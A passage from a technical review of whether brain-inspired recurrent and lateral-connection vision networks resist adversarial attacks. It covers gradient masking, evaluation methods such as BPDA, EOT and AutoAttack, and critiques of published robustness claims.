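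With the convergence problem fixed, adversarially trained equilibrium networks did about as well as ordinary ones. The best version of the smaller network had 47.1% accuracy under PGD and 48.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, while an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of similar size had 53.6% and 48.5%. Without adversarial training, an equilibrium network with 92.5% clean accuracy fell to 0% under attack, so settling to a stable state gave no protection by itself.

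### Discontinuous and random networks

Some brain-inspired networks contain operations without a useful gradient. If a neuron either fires or stays silent, its output has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the slope is undefined. The output of a k-winners-take-all layer, which sets all but the layer's largest responses to zero, also has jumps. An attacker can use the true network on the forward pass and the slope of a smooth function that resembles the jump on the backward pass.

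Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They found that the smooth function should replace the real operation only on the backward pass, because using it in both directions weakened the attack or made it fail. They tested BPDA on thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. The original paper on the encoding had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

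BPDA can also replace a whole loop. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean an image in many small steps before classifying it. Its developers dismissed an end-to-end attack because unrolling the loop would take a lot of computation and its gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues kept the loop on the forward pass but replaced it on the backward pass with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This works because the cleaned image looks much like the original. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 46% to 9%.

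The identity function is a poor substitute for most recurrent layers because their responses don't resemble their input. The attacker may therefore have to use a smooth copy of the layer or differentiate only part of the computation. Croce and colleagues attacked a defence that optimises corrections to a network's internal responses for each image. They held the corrections fixed and differentiated only the final pass. At 2/255, robust accuracy was 34.5% under an attack that ignored the defence, 9.5% under PGD with the partial gradient, and 5.6% when APGD replaced PGD.

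Randomness calls for averaging. If a network adds noise to its responses or starts from a random state, every run gives a different gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients of n runs before each attack step:

`gradient = (1/n) * sum of gradient(loss of run i)`

When the noise changes at every time step, a single run covers all T steps. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 1 and the estimate from a single run has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. One run then gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, compared with 84% for the average of 25 runs and 98% for the average of 100.

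The averaging has to happen inside the attack. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined mixes the input with other random images. Its developers had averaged the results of several finished attacks and reported about 57% robust accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues put the mixing inside each PGD step, robust accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network achieved without the defence. More samples may be necessary when the noise is strong. Croce and colleagues used 200 samples per step against a randomised image-cleaning defence and reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 69.7% to 33.7%.

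Randomness in a network also makes a successful attack harder to define. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until it was misclassified. Experimenters should therefore report how often an altered image fools the network over many runs. They can also fix the random numbers and repeat the attack to separate the effects of noise and architecture.

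Newer attack software includes this averaging. The version of APGD that Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) describe in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* averages gradients over several random runs before its main loop. But they tested their improvements on networks without randomness, so their results don't show how well the attack works on a noisy recurrent network.

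### How gradient masking arises

The products of J in the chain-rule formula are one source of numerical problems. If every step halves the effect of a change, the contribution from 20 steps earlier shrinks about a millionfold, and after 150 steps 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. If every step doubles the effect, the number becomes too large to represent after 128 steps.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking gradients do no harm by themselves until they underflow to zero, at which point the affected pixels stop moving. Rounding errors can give the wrong sign earlier, when a tiny gradient is the difference between much larger numbers. Exploding gradients can mislead the attack when the loss rises and falls steeply over very short distances, because the gradient at one point then doesn't predict how the loss changes elsewhere within the 8/255 limit.

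How a network receives the image affects how easily its gradient vanishes. If the image enters at every step, the formula contains B(T), which doesn't pass through any J, so a long run can't make the whole gradient vanish by itself. If the image only sets the starting state, every path from the image to the answer passes through all T steps:

`dh(T)/dx = J(T)J(T-1)...J(1) * dh(0)/dx`

Suppose a single unit follows `h(t) = tanh(2h(t-1))`, where tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. The image sets h(0) to 0.1, and the classifier checks whether the final response is positive. The response climbs towards 0.96, but if h(0) were −0.1, it would fall towards −0.96. The slope of the final response with respect to h(0) is about 0.00007 after 10 steps and about one trillionth after 20. This slope makes the network look almost completely insensitive to h(0), but lowering h(0) by slightly more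 than 0.1 flips the answer.

PGD still finds this change because the sign of the slope is correct. The slope underflows to zero and stops the attack only after roughly 60 steps. However, a small gradient can also reflect real robustness. If the response stays flat across the whole range that epsilon allows, the network is robust to those changes.

Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) use the image only as a starting state, which then changes in continuous time according to an equation. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed a neural ODE in which small changes to that state provably stay small. The proof guarantees that sufficiently small changes are harmless, but not that 8/255 is small enough. Without adversarial training, the network correctly classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 images under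 20-step PGD at about 8/255, but 24.3% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps.

Huang and colleagues traced the apparent robustness to the solver, the program that advances the equation in small steps. Adaptive solvers set the step size using an estimate of their error, and this disturbed the gradients. In one comparison, a network with an adaptive solver kept 71.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while two versions with fixed-step solvers kept 0%. The networks were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't separate the solver's effect from differences in the weights. But they also reported that adaptive solvers did not stop a gradient-free attack or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model.

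Saturation can stop a gradient attack even in a network with few steps. Classifiers usually turn their class scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong class's score is that class's probability, and for the correct class it is the probability minus 1. Suppose the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores −200. Each wrong class then has a probability of about exp(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the wrong classes' probabilities as 0 and the correct class's as 1. Every gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD can't change any pixels.

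Tramèr and colleagues found scores like these in a defence that used an unusual training loss. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 24% under standard attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant reduced this to 18%, and attacking with a loss based directly on the distances the classifier compares reduced it to below 0.5%.

A more general remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that uses the scores themselves rather than the probabilities:

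`DLR = -(correct score - highest other score) / (highest score - third-highest score)`

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged. The choice of loss can matter even when the gradients work. For one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 44.1% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 39.6% with DLR. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to a refined DLR procedure lowered robust accuracy to 38.9%.

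### The saturated networks of 2017

One of the first brain-inspired defences to fail also relied on saturation. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) based its defence on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. An artificial neuron may add up thousands of inputs, so an attacker can combine thousands of tiny changes. In a real dendrite, only tens to hundreds of inputs simply add up, because active electrical processes limit the number. Many parts of the dendrite also behave like switches far below or far above their threshold, where a small change has little effect.

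They trained ordinary feedforward networks, without modelling dendrites, and added a penalty that pushed units into the flat parts of their response curves. For a sigmoid unit, whose output s rises from 0 to 1, the penalty was proportional to the slope of the curve, s(1 − s). For a ReLU unit, which turns negative inputs into zero, they penalised positive inputs. The networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the attack was FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

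A saturated convolutional network looked robust, keeping 98.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 5.6% for the same network with ordinary training and 83.8% with adversarial training. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks, each aimed at a particular wrong digit. For some pairs of digits, 30 million steps of gradient descent failed to fool a saturated network. A second method, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed in most cases after 1,000 steps. Nayebi and Ganguli found that an image could change a great deal without affecting the network's output, and they attributed the robustness to this.

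Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) showed in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* that the attack had probably failed for numerical reasons. They rebuilt the two fully connected networks. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged and the network classified it as before. For the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

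The repair was simple. Brendel and Bethge reduced the gain of the sigmoid units, meaning the factor that multiplies their input, but only while computing the gradient. With an input of 20, a sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so s(1 − s) is zero. Halving the gain gives an output of 0.99995 and a slope of about 0.000045. The output has barely changed, but the attacker now has a usable gradient. For the ReLU network, the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the activations of the last layer. They then tested the altered images on the original saturated networks:

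| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ordinary gradient | FGSM, stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, Nayebi and Ganguli | 97.0% | 94.4% | Not tried |
| Sigmoid, rebuilt by Brendel and Bethge | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, Nayebi and Ganguli | 95.2% | 94.6% | Not tried |
| ReLU, rebuilt by Brendel and Bethge | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

A single step was enough, so the 30-million-step attack on the original network seems to have failed because of its gradient. The image kept changing during that attack, so zero gradients can't fully explain the failure, although unreliable ones could. But Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, and conceded that their networks might differ from the original ones. They also didn't rebuild the convolutional network, which had the best results. The original claim still lost its support, even though nobody directly attacked the original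 networks with the repaired gradient.

None of these networks was recurrent, but a recurrent network with saturating units can have the same problem more severely, because the small slopes multiply over time steps as well as layers.

### Attacks that don't depend on the network's own gradient

Even a careful end-to-end attack needs independent checks. The easiest is to restart PGD from several random points, since different starts can lead to different adversarial examples. An image should count as misclassified if any attempt with any kind of attack succeeds.

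Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from the loss alone. The attacker draws a random pattern v of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and measures the loss after a small step c along the pattern and after the same step in the opposite direction:

`estimate = v * (loss(x + cv) - loss(x - cv)) / (2c)`

SPSA averages over many patterns to approximate the gradient, which the attacker then uses as in PGD. Because its two measurements are some distance apart, SPSA can detect a rise or fall in the loss that the slope at a single point does not show. The attack's strength depends on how many patterns and rounds it uses. Huang and colleagues used 32 patterns in each of 20 rounds, which is few for an image with 3,072 values.

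The Square attack changes a randomly placed square patch of the image as far as epsilon allows, keeps the change if the loss improves, and repeats. It doesn't estimate a gradient. Both Square and SPSA need the model's scores, so both can fail if the scores are almost constant. RayS needs only the final label. Croce and colleagues used it against a defence that changes each image to make the classifier more confident in its current answer. The defence's developers had reported 79.2% robust accuracy, but under RayS the classifier's robust accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Heavy randomness weakens all these methods, because the attacker can't tell whether the image or the noise changed the score or label.

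Transfer attacks work best from a model that closely resembles the target. For a recurrent network, good candidates are copies with the same weights that run for fewer steps, have the noise switched off, or use smoother units. Brendel and Bethge's reduced-gain network was one such near copy. A separately trained network with the same architecture can be too different. Tramèr and colleagues noted that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so a failed transfer attack can't support a claim of 40% robust accuracy.

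AutoAttack combines several of these methods. Its standard version runs two forms of APGD with different losses, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and Square. Its version for randomised models runs APGD with EOT. AutoAttack is a sensible minimum test, but it can't detect which state a recurrent network uses for its output or whether an equilibrium solver has converged. Yang and colleagues found it weaker than ten-step PGD on some of their equilibrium networks.

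AutoAttack can also mislead when its images are transferred to another model, because by default it returns the original image when it fails to fool the model it is attacking. Croce and colleagues examined a network that added a neural ODE layer to an adversarially trained classifier. The full network had 60.9% robust accuracy on AutoAttack images transferred from the classifier, but many of those images were unaltered. Its robust accuracy fell to 52.2% on APGD images that maximized the loss, whether or not they fooled the classifier. The classifier alone had 53.9%, so the added layer gave no protection.

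### Warning signs and what they prove

An end-to-end white-box attack has more information than any gradient-free, transfer or first-pass attack, so it should do at least as well. If one of the others lowers accuracy further at the same epsilon, the end-to-end attack has missed adversarial examples, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. This happened with thermometer encoding, where accuracy was 67% under a transfer attack but 80% under the developers' white-box attack.

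A network that shows the sign can still have some robustness. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), high white-box accuracy together with fair accuracy under black-box attacks, which don't use the model's gradients, points to a mixture of masking and real improvement. The gradients may also be unsound when the sign is absent, because the other attacks may be weak too. For instance, if an end-to-end attack beats a first-pass attack on a recurrent network, this shows only that the first-pass attack was weaker.

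Accuracy that stays well above zero at a very large epsilon proves that the attack is failing. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give all of them the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can get no more than 10% right. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with nearly 40% accuracy at this limit. A numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials was making the attack fail, although the defence's developers had taken the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. After Tramèr and colleagues removed this chain and strengthened the attack, robust accuracy at a limit of about 8/255 fell from 57% to under 5%.

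An attack that reduces a model's accuracy to 0% at a large epsilon may still miss adversarial examples at a small one, such as 8/255, where they are rarer. Its success at the large epsilon therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy measured at the small one is real robustness.

If accuracy keeps falling as the attacker adds steps or random samples, the attack hasn't converged, and even the lowest figure is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack. For example, the neural ODE's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 24.3% when the attack went from 20 to 1,000 steps, while that of an adversarially trained network in the same experiment fell only from 45.2% to 44.7%.

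An attack can converge slowly because the experimenter chose poor settings, so slow convergence doesn't prove masking. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a group of networks whose training gave no reason to suspect masking. The developers had reported 48% robust accuracy against a ten-step attack. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. More steps made no difference, but repeating the attack from new starting points reduced it to 7%. Robust accuracy fell to 0% when they added an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and works back towards the original.

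Measured robust accuracy can stop falling as an attack takes more steps and still be far too high. In Yang and colleagues' unconverged equilibrium network, it was 79.97% with 10 PGD steps and 80.10% with 1,000, although the Square attack had already established an upper bound of 5.95%.

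## Do learned lateral connections make a network harder to fool?

Brain-inspired networks that add only lateral connections to an ordinary convolutional network should be the easiest place to measure what recurrence does, but hardly anyone has attacked them. Most of their developers measured accuracy on clean, noisy or partly hidden images. *KerCNNs* (Montobbio, Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues, 2019) used a single-step attack and found large gains from calculated lateral weights but little from learned ones. *The effect of recurrence on adversarial robustness* (Sharma, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that recurrence raised adversarial robustness in some settings and lowered it in others.

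### How each network gets its lateral weights

The most common method is to train the lateral weights together with all the others. Liang and Hu (2015), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network for Object Recognition*, put lateral connections into every convolutional layer. Their network beat the best models of the time on four datasets of photographs and digits, with fewer trainable parameters. Spoerer and colleagues also trained their lateral weights this way and summed the classification error over all four time steps, which pushed the network to classify images correctly in early steps.

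Hu and Mihalas (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields*, set the lateral weights without labels. They trained an ordinary network, froze its weights, and then measured how strongly pairs of units responded together:

`W_jk = mean(c_j * c_k) / (mean(c_j) * mean(c_k)) - 1`

Here c_j and c_k are the feedforward responses of two units, and the means cover all training images. Suppose both units have a mean response of 0.2. If they respond independently, their product averages 0.04 and the weight is 0. If the product averages 0.06, the weight is +0.5, and if it averages 0.02, the weight is −0.5. In the finished network, called CNNEx, these weights scale each unit's response:

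`h_j = c_j * (1 + a * sum of W_jk * c_k)`

The sum runs over the unit's neighbours, and a is a small constant. Because the lateral signal multiplies the feedforward response, it can strengthen or weaken an active unit but can't switch on a silent one. CNNEx applies this step only once, so it has lateral connections but no loop. In *Contextual Integration in Cortical and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Iyer, Hu and Mihalas (2020) defended this shortcut by pointing out that the lateral effects are small, averaging 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.12 across 200 natural images.

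Montobbio and colleagues calculated their lateral weights from the feedforward filters. For every pair of filters and every relative position, they multiplied the overlapping weights, added up the products, and passed the sum through a sigmoid. They then normalised the results so that the weights reaching each unit add up to 1. If K is the resulting kernel, each time step averages a layer's responses with a filtered copy of themselves:

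`h(t) = (K*h(t-1) + h(t-1)) / 2`

This adds no trainable parameters. It also has no inhibition, because a sigmoid's output is always positive. Before normalisation, two filters whose products sum to 1 get a value of 0.73, unrelated filters get 0.5, and filters whose products sum to −1 get 0.27.

Park, Zhang and Choe (2025), in *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, built two networks. LC-CNN is recurrent and reuses one trained lateral kernel for up to five loops. They say it has the same architecture as Liang and Hu's network. LCEI-CNN separates excitation from inhibition by using two sets of lateral weights, with a training penalty that pushes one set towards positive values and the other towards negative ones. It sends activity through these weights only once, so it is not recurrent.

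CORnet, a family of networks modelled on the ventral stream, differs from classical recurrent networks in how information moves between layers at each time step. Sharma added this more biological form of recurrence to a scaled-down ResNet.

| Network | Compared with | Tested on | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Hu's network | Leading models of 2015 | Clean images | FGSM, on a small later version |
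| Spoerer and colleagues' lateral network | Feedforward networks with larger kernels or more features | Debris, overlapping digits, Gaussian noise | FGSM, on the same small version |
| CNNEx | The same network with no lateral weights or uniform ones | Two kinds of random noise | None |
| KerCNN | The same network without lateral weights | Blurred patches, shifted strips | FGSM |
| LC-CNN | A feedforward network with as many parameters | Clean images | None |
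| LCEI-CNN | The same network without the penalty | Clean images | None |
| Sharma's recurrent ResNet | A scaled-down ResNet | Several kinds of noise | Mixed results |

Dapello and colleagues found that CORnet-S became substantially more robust to white-box attacks when they put a simulated visual cortex in front of it. Its own recurrence had therefore left plenty of room for improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how robust CORnet-S would be without recurrence.

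### Gains on noise and clutter

Hu and Mihalas tested CNNEx's lateral connections on handwritten digits with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. With half the pixels changed, the connections raised accuracy from 46.9% to 63.3%, but they lowered accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 97.1%. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, and a penalty on large weights made the plain network better at handling noise, and lateral connections then added only about 6 points. On CIFAR-10, lateral connections usually added one or two points without these measures and almost nothing with both.

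As a control, Iyer and colleagues gave every lateral connection in a layer the same weight. On the noisiest digits, this network was 47.9% accurate, compared with 48.3% for the plain network and 63.0% for CNNEx. The uniform network had as many lateral connections as CNNEx and did as much computation, so the benefit came from the pattern of the weights.

Hu and Mihalas described added noise as a random, untargeted adversarial attack, but both CNNEx papers left tests with real adversarial images to future work. PGD would be easy to run on CNNEx because there is no long loop to unroll, but the attacker would need to include the lateral step in the gradient.

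The lateral step gives such an attacker a second way to change a unit's response. Suppose a unit and its only neighbour both respond with 1, and the lateral weight times a is 0.12. The unit's final response is then 1.12. It rises by 0.125 if the attacker raises both feedforward responses by 0.1, and by 0.099 if the attacker raises the unit's own by 0.1 and lowers its neighbour's by the same amount. The connection amplifies a shared change and hardly weakens an opposite one, so resistance to random noise doesn't show whether CNNEx would resist PGD.

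Spoerer and colleagues' results on clutter also depend on which conditions are compared. Their lateral network misread fewer overlapping digits than the feedforward control with larger kernels, 2.5% against 3.7% with three digits and 12.3% against 14.0% with five. But the two extra digits raised both error rates by about 10 percentage points. After training on digits under heavy debris, the control misread 0.3% of digits without debris and the lateral network misread 2.1%.

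These networks had seen clutter or debris during training. Montobbio and colleagues argued that learned recurrence helps a network master a difficult task but doesn't help it handle disturbances it never trained on. For an ordinarily trained network, an adversarial attack is one of those disturbances.

### A single-step attack on KerCNN

Montobbio and colleagues trained only on clean images and then tested their networks with FGSM. The plain network had two convolutional layers and, for handwritten digits, only 7,482 parameters. KerCNN added lateral connections to one or both layers and ran each layer for up to six steps, or four on CIFAR-10. The table gives the epsilon at which KerCNN gained the most on each dataset:

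| Dataset | Epsilon | Plain network | Best KerCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15 | 38.1% | 69.2% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.1 | 28.2% | 48.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 18.5% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 10.8% | 25.6% |

The two networks had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, so KerCNN didn't gain simply by being a better classifier. The gain was also consistent across datasets. But FGSM is a weak attack, and one result shows that it missed adversarial examples. On MNIST, the plain network's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 14.8% when epsilon increased from 0.2 to 0.25. True robust accuracy can't rise with epsilon, because every image within the smaller limit is also within the larger one.

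Montobbio and colleagues also picked the best number of steps separately for each epsilon, from as many as 36 combinations, but a user won't know the size of an attack in advance. They acknowledged this problem and noted that two or three steps in each layer beat the plain network in nearly all tests. A fixed setting would therefore keep some advantage under FGSM, although the figures in the table would be lower.

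The KerCNN paper doesn't specify whether each KerCNN was tested on images generated by attacking that same network. The paper's attack formula uses the gradient of the network's loss, and PyTorch, the software used, traces this gradient through every lateral step by default. However, the paper's example images came from an attack on the plain network. If the KerCNNs weren't attacked directly, the results come from a transfer attack and overstate robustness even more.

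The size of the attack on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. If the epsilon of 0.015 applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, it is about 4/255. But the experimenters normalised the images by their standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. If they applied epsilon after normalising, the limit was only about 1/255.

The equation for KerCNN suggests a simple explanation for at least part of the gain. The lateral update contains no ReLU or other nonlinear function, so all of a layer's lateral steps combine into one fixed linear filter:

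`h(T) = ((I + K)/2)^(T-1) h(1)`

A trained KerCNN is therefore the same as a feedforward network with one extra filter after each convolution. K averages over 9 by 9 positions in all 16 feature maps of a layer. If the feedforward filters were all unrelated, K would be close to a plain blur. Broad patterns of activity pass through a blur almost unchanged, while each update roughly halves a fine pattern that K averages to zero. Six time steps include five updates, which shrink such a pattern to about 1/32 of its original size.

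A blur like this could make attacks that rely on fine patterns less effective. An attacker who differentiates through the filter can still choose broader patterns, and training can give later layers larger weights that partly restore what the blur removed. A factor of 32 is also far too small to make gradients vanish numerically. KerCNN's lateral steps therefore give no strong reason to suspect gradient masking, and the main doubt about KerCNN is that FGSM is a weak attack. A control with uniform lateral weights, like the one for CNNEx, would show whether the similarity between filters matters or whether any blur of the same width would have the same effect.

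The networks also differed in training noise, because the experimenters applied 20% dropout to the lateral signals, which the plain network doesn't have. Greco and Siegel (2025) found that their recurrent convolutional networks with top-down feedback resisted noise and adversarial attacks only if training had included random silencing, which imitated the variability of real neurons. That finding concerns feedback rather than lateral connections, but it shows why both networks in a comparison need the same training noise.

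Montobbio and colleagues also tested learned lateral weights of the kind used by Liang and Hu and by Spoerer and colleagues. Learned weights in the first layer added 4,096 parameters, so they shrank the second layer's feedforward kernels from 5 by 5 to 3 by 3 to bring the total back to 7,482. In most of the experiments with altered images, including the patches and shifted strips, the network with learned weights was no more accurate than the plain network. It also had dropout on its lateral signals, so dropout alone can't explain KerCNN's gains. It beat KerCNN only under FGSM at an epsilon above 0.2, with lateral connections in the first layer, when the plain network's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

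This is the most direct evidence on whether learned lateral connections protect a network, and it isn't encouraging. Even under FGSM, a weak attack that tends to exaggerate robustness, any gains were much smaller than KerCNN's. However, the networks were tiny, and their smaller feedforward kernels may have offset some of the benefit of recurrence.

### What counts as a matched control?

A recurrent network reuses its weights, so no ordinary feedforward network can match its parameter count, computation and depth at once. Spoerer and colleagues' lateral network had 28,330 parameters, of which 18,432 were lateral weights. The network used these lateral weights three times, because the first of its four steps had no earlier responses. If the unrolled network learned separate lateral weights for each use, it would have 65,194 parameters. This larger network would match the recurrent one in depth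 and computation, while a network with about 28,000 parameters would match it in parameter count.

Spoerer and colleagues used two controls with roughly as many parameters as the lateral network. One had 64 features in each layer instead of 32. It did much worse on debris than the lateral network despite having more parameters (38,218), so extra parameters alone don't explain the benefit of recurrence. The other control had kernels of 5 by 5 pixels instead of 3 by 3, and did much better than the one with more features. The researchers suggested that its units benefit from receiving input from a larger part of the image, as units in a recurrent network do. But this control only partly matches the image area available to the lateral network, whose first-layer units can draw on 9 by 9 pixels after four steps.

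A larger receptive field gives a unit more context for recognition, but it also contains more pixels that an attacker can change. If a recurrent network is more robust than a control with smaller receptive fields, the difference may come from receptive field size rather than the repeated computation.

Park and colleagues compared LC-CNN with a feedforward network that had the same number of parameters but did less computation. The feedforward network has two convolutions in a row, while LC-CNN with five loops has seven. LC-CNN reached 58.6% clean accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, compared with 50.0% for the feedforward network. Park and colleagues noted that extra loops amount to extra layers and that deeper networks tend to perform better. A comparison with a feedforward network that has seven separate convolutions would show whether LC-CNN's loops add anything beyond depth.

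The difference in clean accuracy would also complicate a comparison under attack. Suppose an attack reduces the control's accuracy from 50% to 25% and the recurrent network's from 58% to 29%. The recurrent network's robust accuracy is four points higher, but the attack fooled both networks on half of the images they had classified correctly. Experimenters should report both robust accuracy and the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds.

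An attacker would also have to check for gradient masking in Park and colleagues' networks. LC-CNN's responses become sparser with every loop, and inactive ReLU units have zero gradient. LCEI-CNN passes its excitatory and inhibitory signals through tanh functions, which flatten when their inputs are large. A gradient attack might still work, but both properties are reasons to add a gradient-free attack.

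A ResNet is an awkward control for recurrence. Each of its blocks adds a correction to its input, `h + g(h)`. If all the blocks shared weights, the network would apply the same correction repeatedly, as a simple recurrent network does. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) uses this similarity to argue that a ResNet approximates a particular recurrent network. Comparing a ResNet with a recurrent version of it may therefore measure the effect of shared weights, extra steps or a different order of updates more than that of recurrence itself.

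### Averaging out noise

Sharma's thesis used a scaled-down ResNet as its baseline. Sharma varied the type of noise to separate general effects of recurrence from effects specific to one type. Recurrence had a mixed effect on adversarial robustness, but it made the network's feature maps, the grids of responses inside its layers, more resilient to perturbations. Sharma concluded that biological recurrence lets the network average out white noise over space and time.

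The mixed result counts against any general rule that recurrence protects a network. More stable feature maps don't prove that a network is harder to fool, because the difference between the classes may shrink along with the effect of the attack, as the sensitivity formula showed.

Averaging plausibly explains resistance to white noise, but it protects much less against an attacker, who can push all the responses in the same direction so that nothing cancels out. Averaging does remove an attack that raises some responses and lowers others by the same amount. But an end-to-end attack follows the gradient through the averaging, so it will favour changes that averaging doesn't remove.

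Averaging over time also reduces noise only if the noise changes from one step to the next. Averaging over four steps with independent noise would halve the noise, but if a network receives the same noisy photograph at every step, averaging over time removes none of it. Lateral connections can still average over neighbouring positions.

*Seeing in the dark with recurrent convolutional neural networks* (2018) studies object recognition in sequences of very noisy images, where averaging over time is more useful. Recurrence in the early layers improved accuracy and confidence. The researchers speculated that it might also help against adversarial attacks and planned to test this later. But an attacker who can alter a whole sequence can push every frame in the same harmful direction, and averaging the frames would leave the attack intact.

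### The closest strong test

No one appears to have published an AutoAttack test of a convolutional network whose only addition is lateral recurrence, or to have adversarially trained such a network alongside a matched feedforward control. We therefore don't know how much robust accuracy the networks of Liang and Hu, Spoerer and colleagues, and Park and colleagues would keep at 8/255, or whether KerCNN's advantage would survive PGD. But no one has shown that lateral connections can't help. Suitable weights could in principle damp perturbations in the directions that attackers use, and adversarial training might find those weights.

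Of the networks tested against strong attacks, the equilibrium networks that Yang and colleagues studied are the most similar to networks with lateral connections. They did about as well as ordinary networks after adversarial training, but without it they had zero accuracy under attack. Equilibrium networks run until their responses settle, while most lateral networks stop after a few steps, so the results may not carry over exactly. Even so, repeating a layer is unlikely to protect a network trained only on clean images.

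## Does competition between neurons make a network harder to fool?

In sparse coding, units inhibit one another in proportion to how much their preferred features overlap. Only a few units stay active, and together they represent the whole image. The features determine the lateral weights, so these need no separate training. The best-known network of this kind is the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues published in 2008. Vision researchers use it as a model of the primary visual cortex, where activity is also sparse.

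Since 2018, several groups have reported that classifiers with an LCA layer resist adversarial images. Most tested images made against ordinary networks, so their results are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who knows about the LCA layer.

### How the layer settles on a sparse code

Each unit k has a feature Φ_k, a pattern of pixel values scaled to length 1, and its response a_k measures how much of that feature the image s contains. The layer looks for the responses that minimise

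`E = 1/2 * ||s - sum(a_k * Φ_k)||^2 + λ * sum(a_k)`

The first term is the squared error between the image and its reconstruction from the features, weighted by the responses. The second term penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Responses can't be negative.

To find this minimum, each unit has an internal state u_k, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, use this version of the update:

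`du_k/dt = (1/τ) * (b_k - u_k - sum over other units n of G_kn * a_n)`

`a_k = u_k - λ if u_k is above λ, otherwise 0`

The drive b_k measures how well the image matches the unit's feature by summing their pixel-by-pixel products. The term −u_k is a leak that pulls the state back towards zero. G_kn is the overlap between two features, so units with similar features inhibit each other most. A unit below the threshold λ does not inhibit any other unit. The constant τ sets how quickly the state changes.

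Suppose two features have an overlap of 0.5, λ is 0.1, and the image is exactly the first feature. The drives are then 1 and 0.5. If each time step moves each unit's state halfway towards its drive minus its current inhibition, the second unit's response rises to 0.175 at the second step, then declines as the first unit inhibits it more, and reaches zero at the eighth. The first unit settles at 0.9. A feedforward layer with the same threshold would give 0.9 and 0.4, which counts part of the image twice. E would be 0.195 for the feedforward layer and 0.095 for the LCA.

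The layer learns its features without labels. Once it has settled, each active unit's feature moves slightly towards whatever part of the image the reconstruction missed. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (2024) explains that adapting the layer to a convolutional network mostly means replacing the matrix products with convolutions. That paper uses LCA layers against a different threat, attackers who try to reconstruct a model's private training data.

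### Why inhibition might steer an attack

Paiton and colleagues based their argument on the set of all images that produce the same response in one unit. For an ordinary unit, this set is flat because the response depends only on how well the image matches the unit's feature. An attacker can therefore add any pattern at right angles to that feature without changing the response.

In the LCA, a pattern at right angles to a unit's feature can change that unit's response. Suppose the image in the two-unit example gains a pattern of length 0.5 that is at right angles to the first feature but partly matches the second. The first unit's drive is still 1, so an ordinary unit would stay at 0.9. But the second unit's drive rises from 0.5 to 0.93, so it becomes active and inhibits the first unit, lowering its response to 0.64. Restoring that response would require more of the first feature in the image,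 so the surface of equal responses bends away from the origin.

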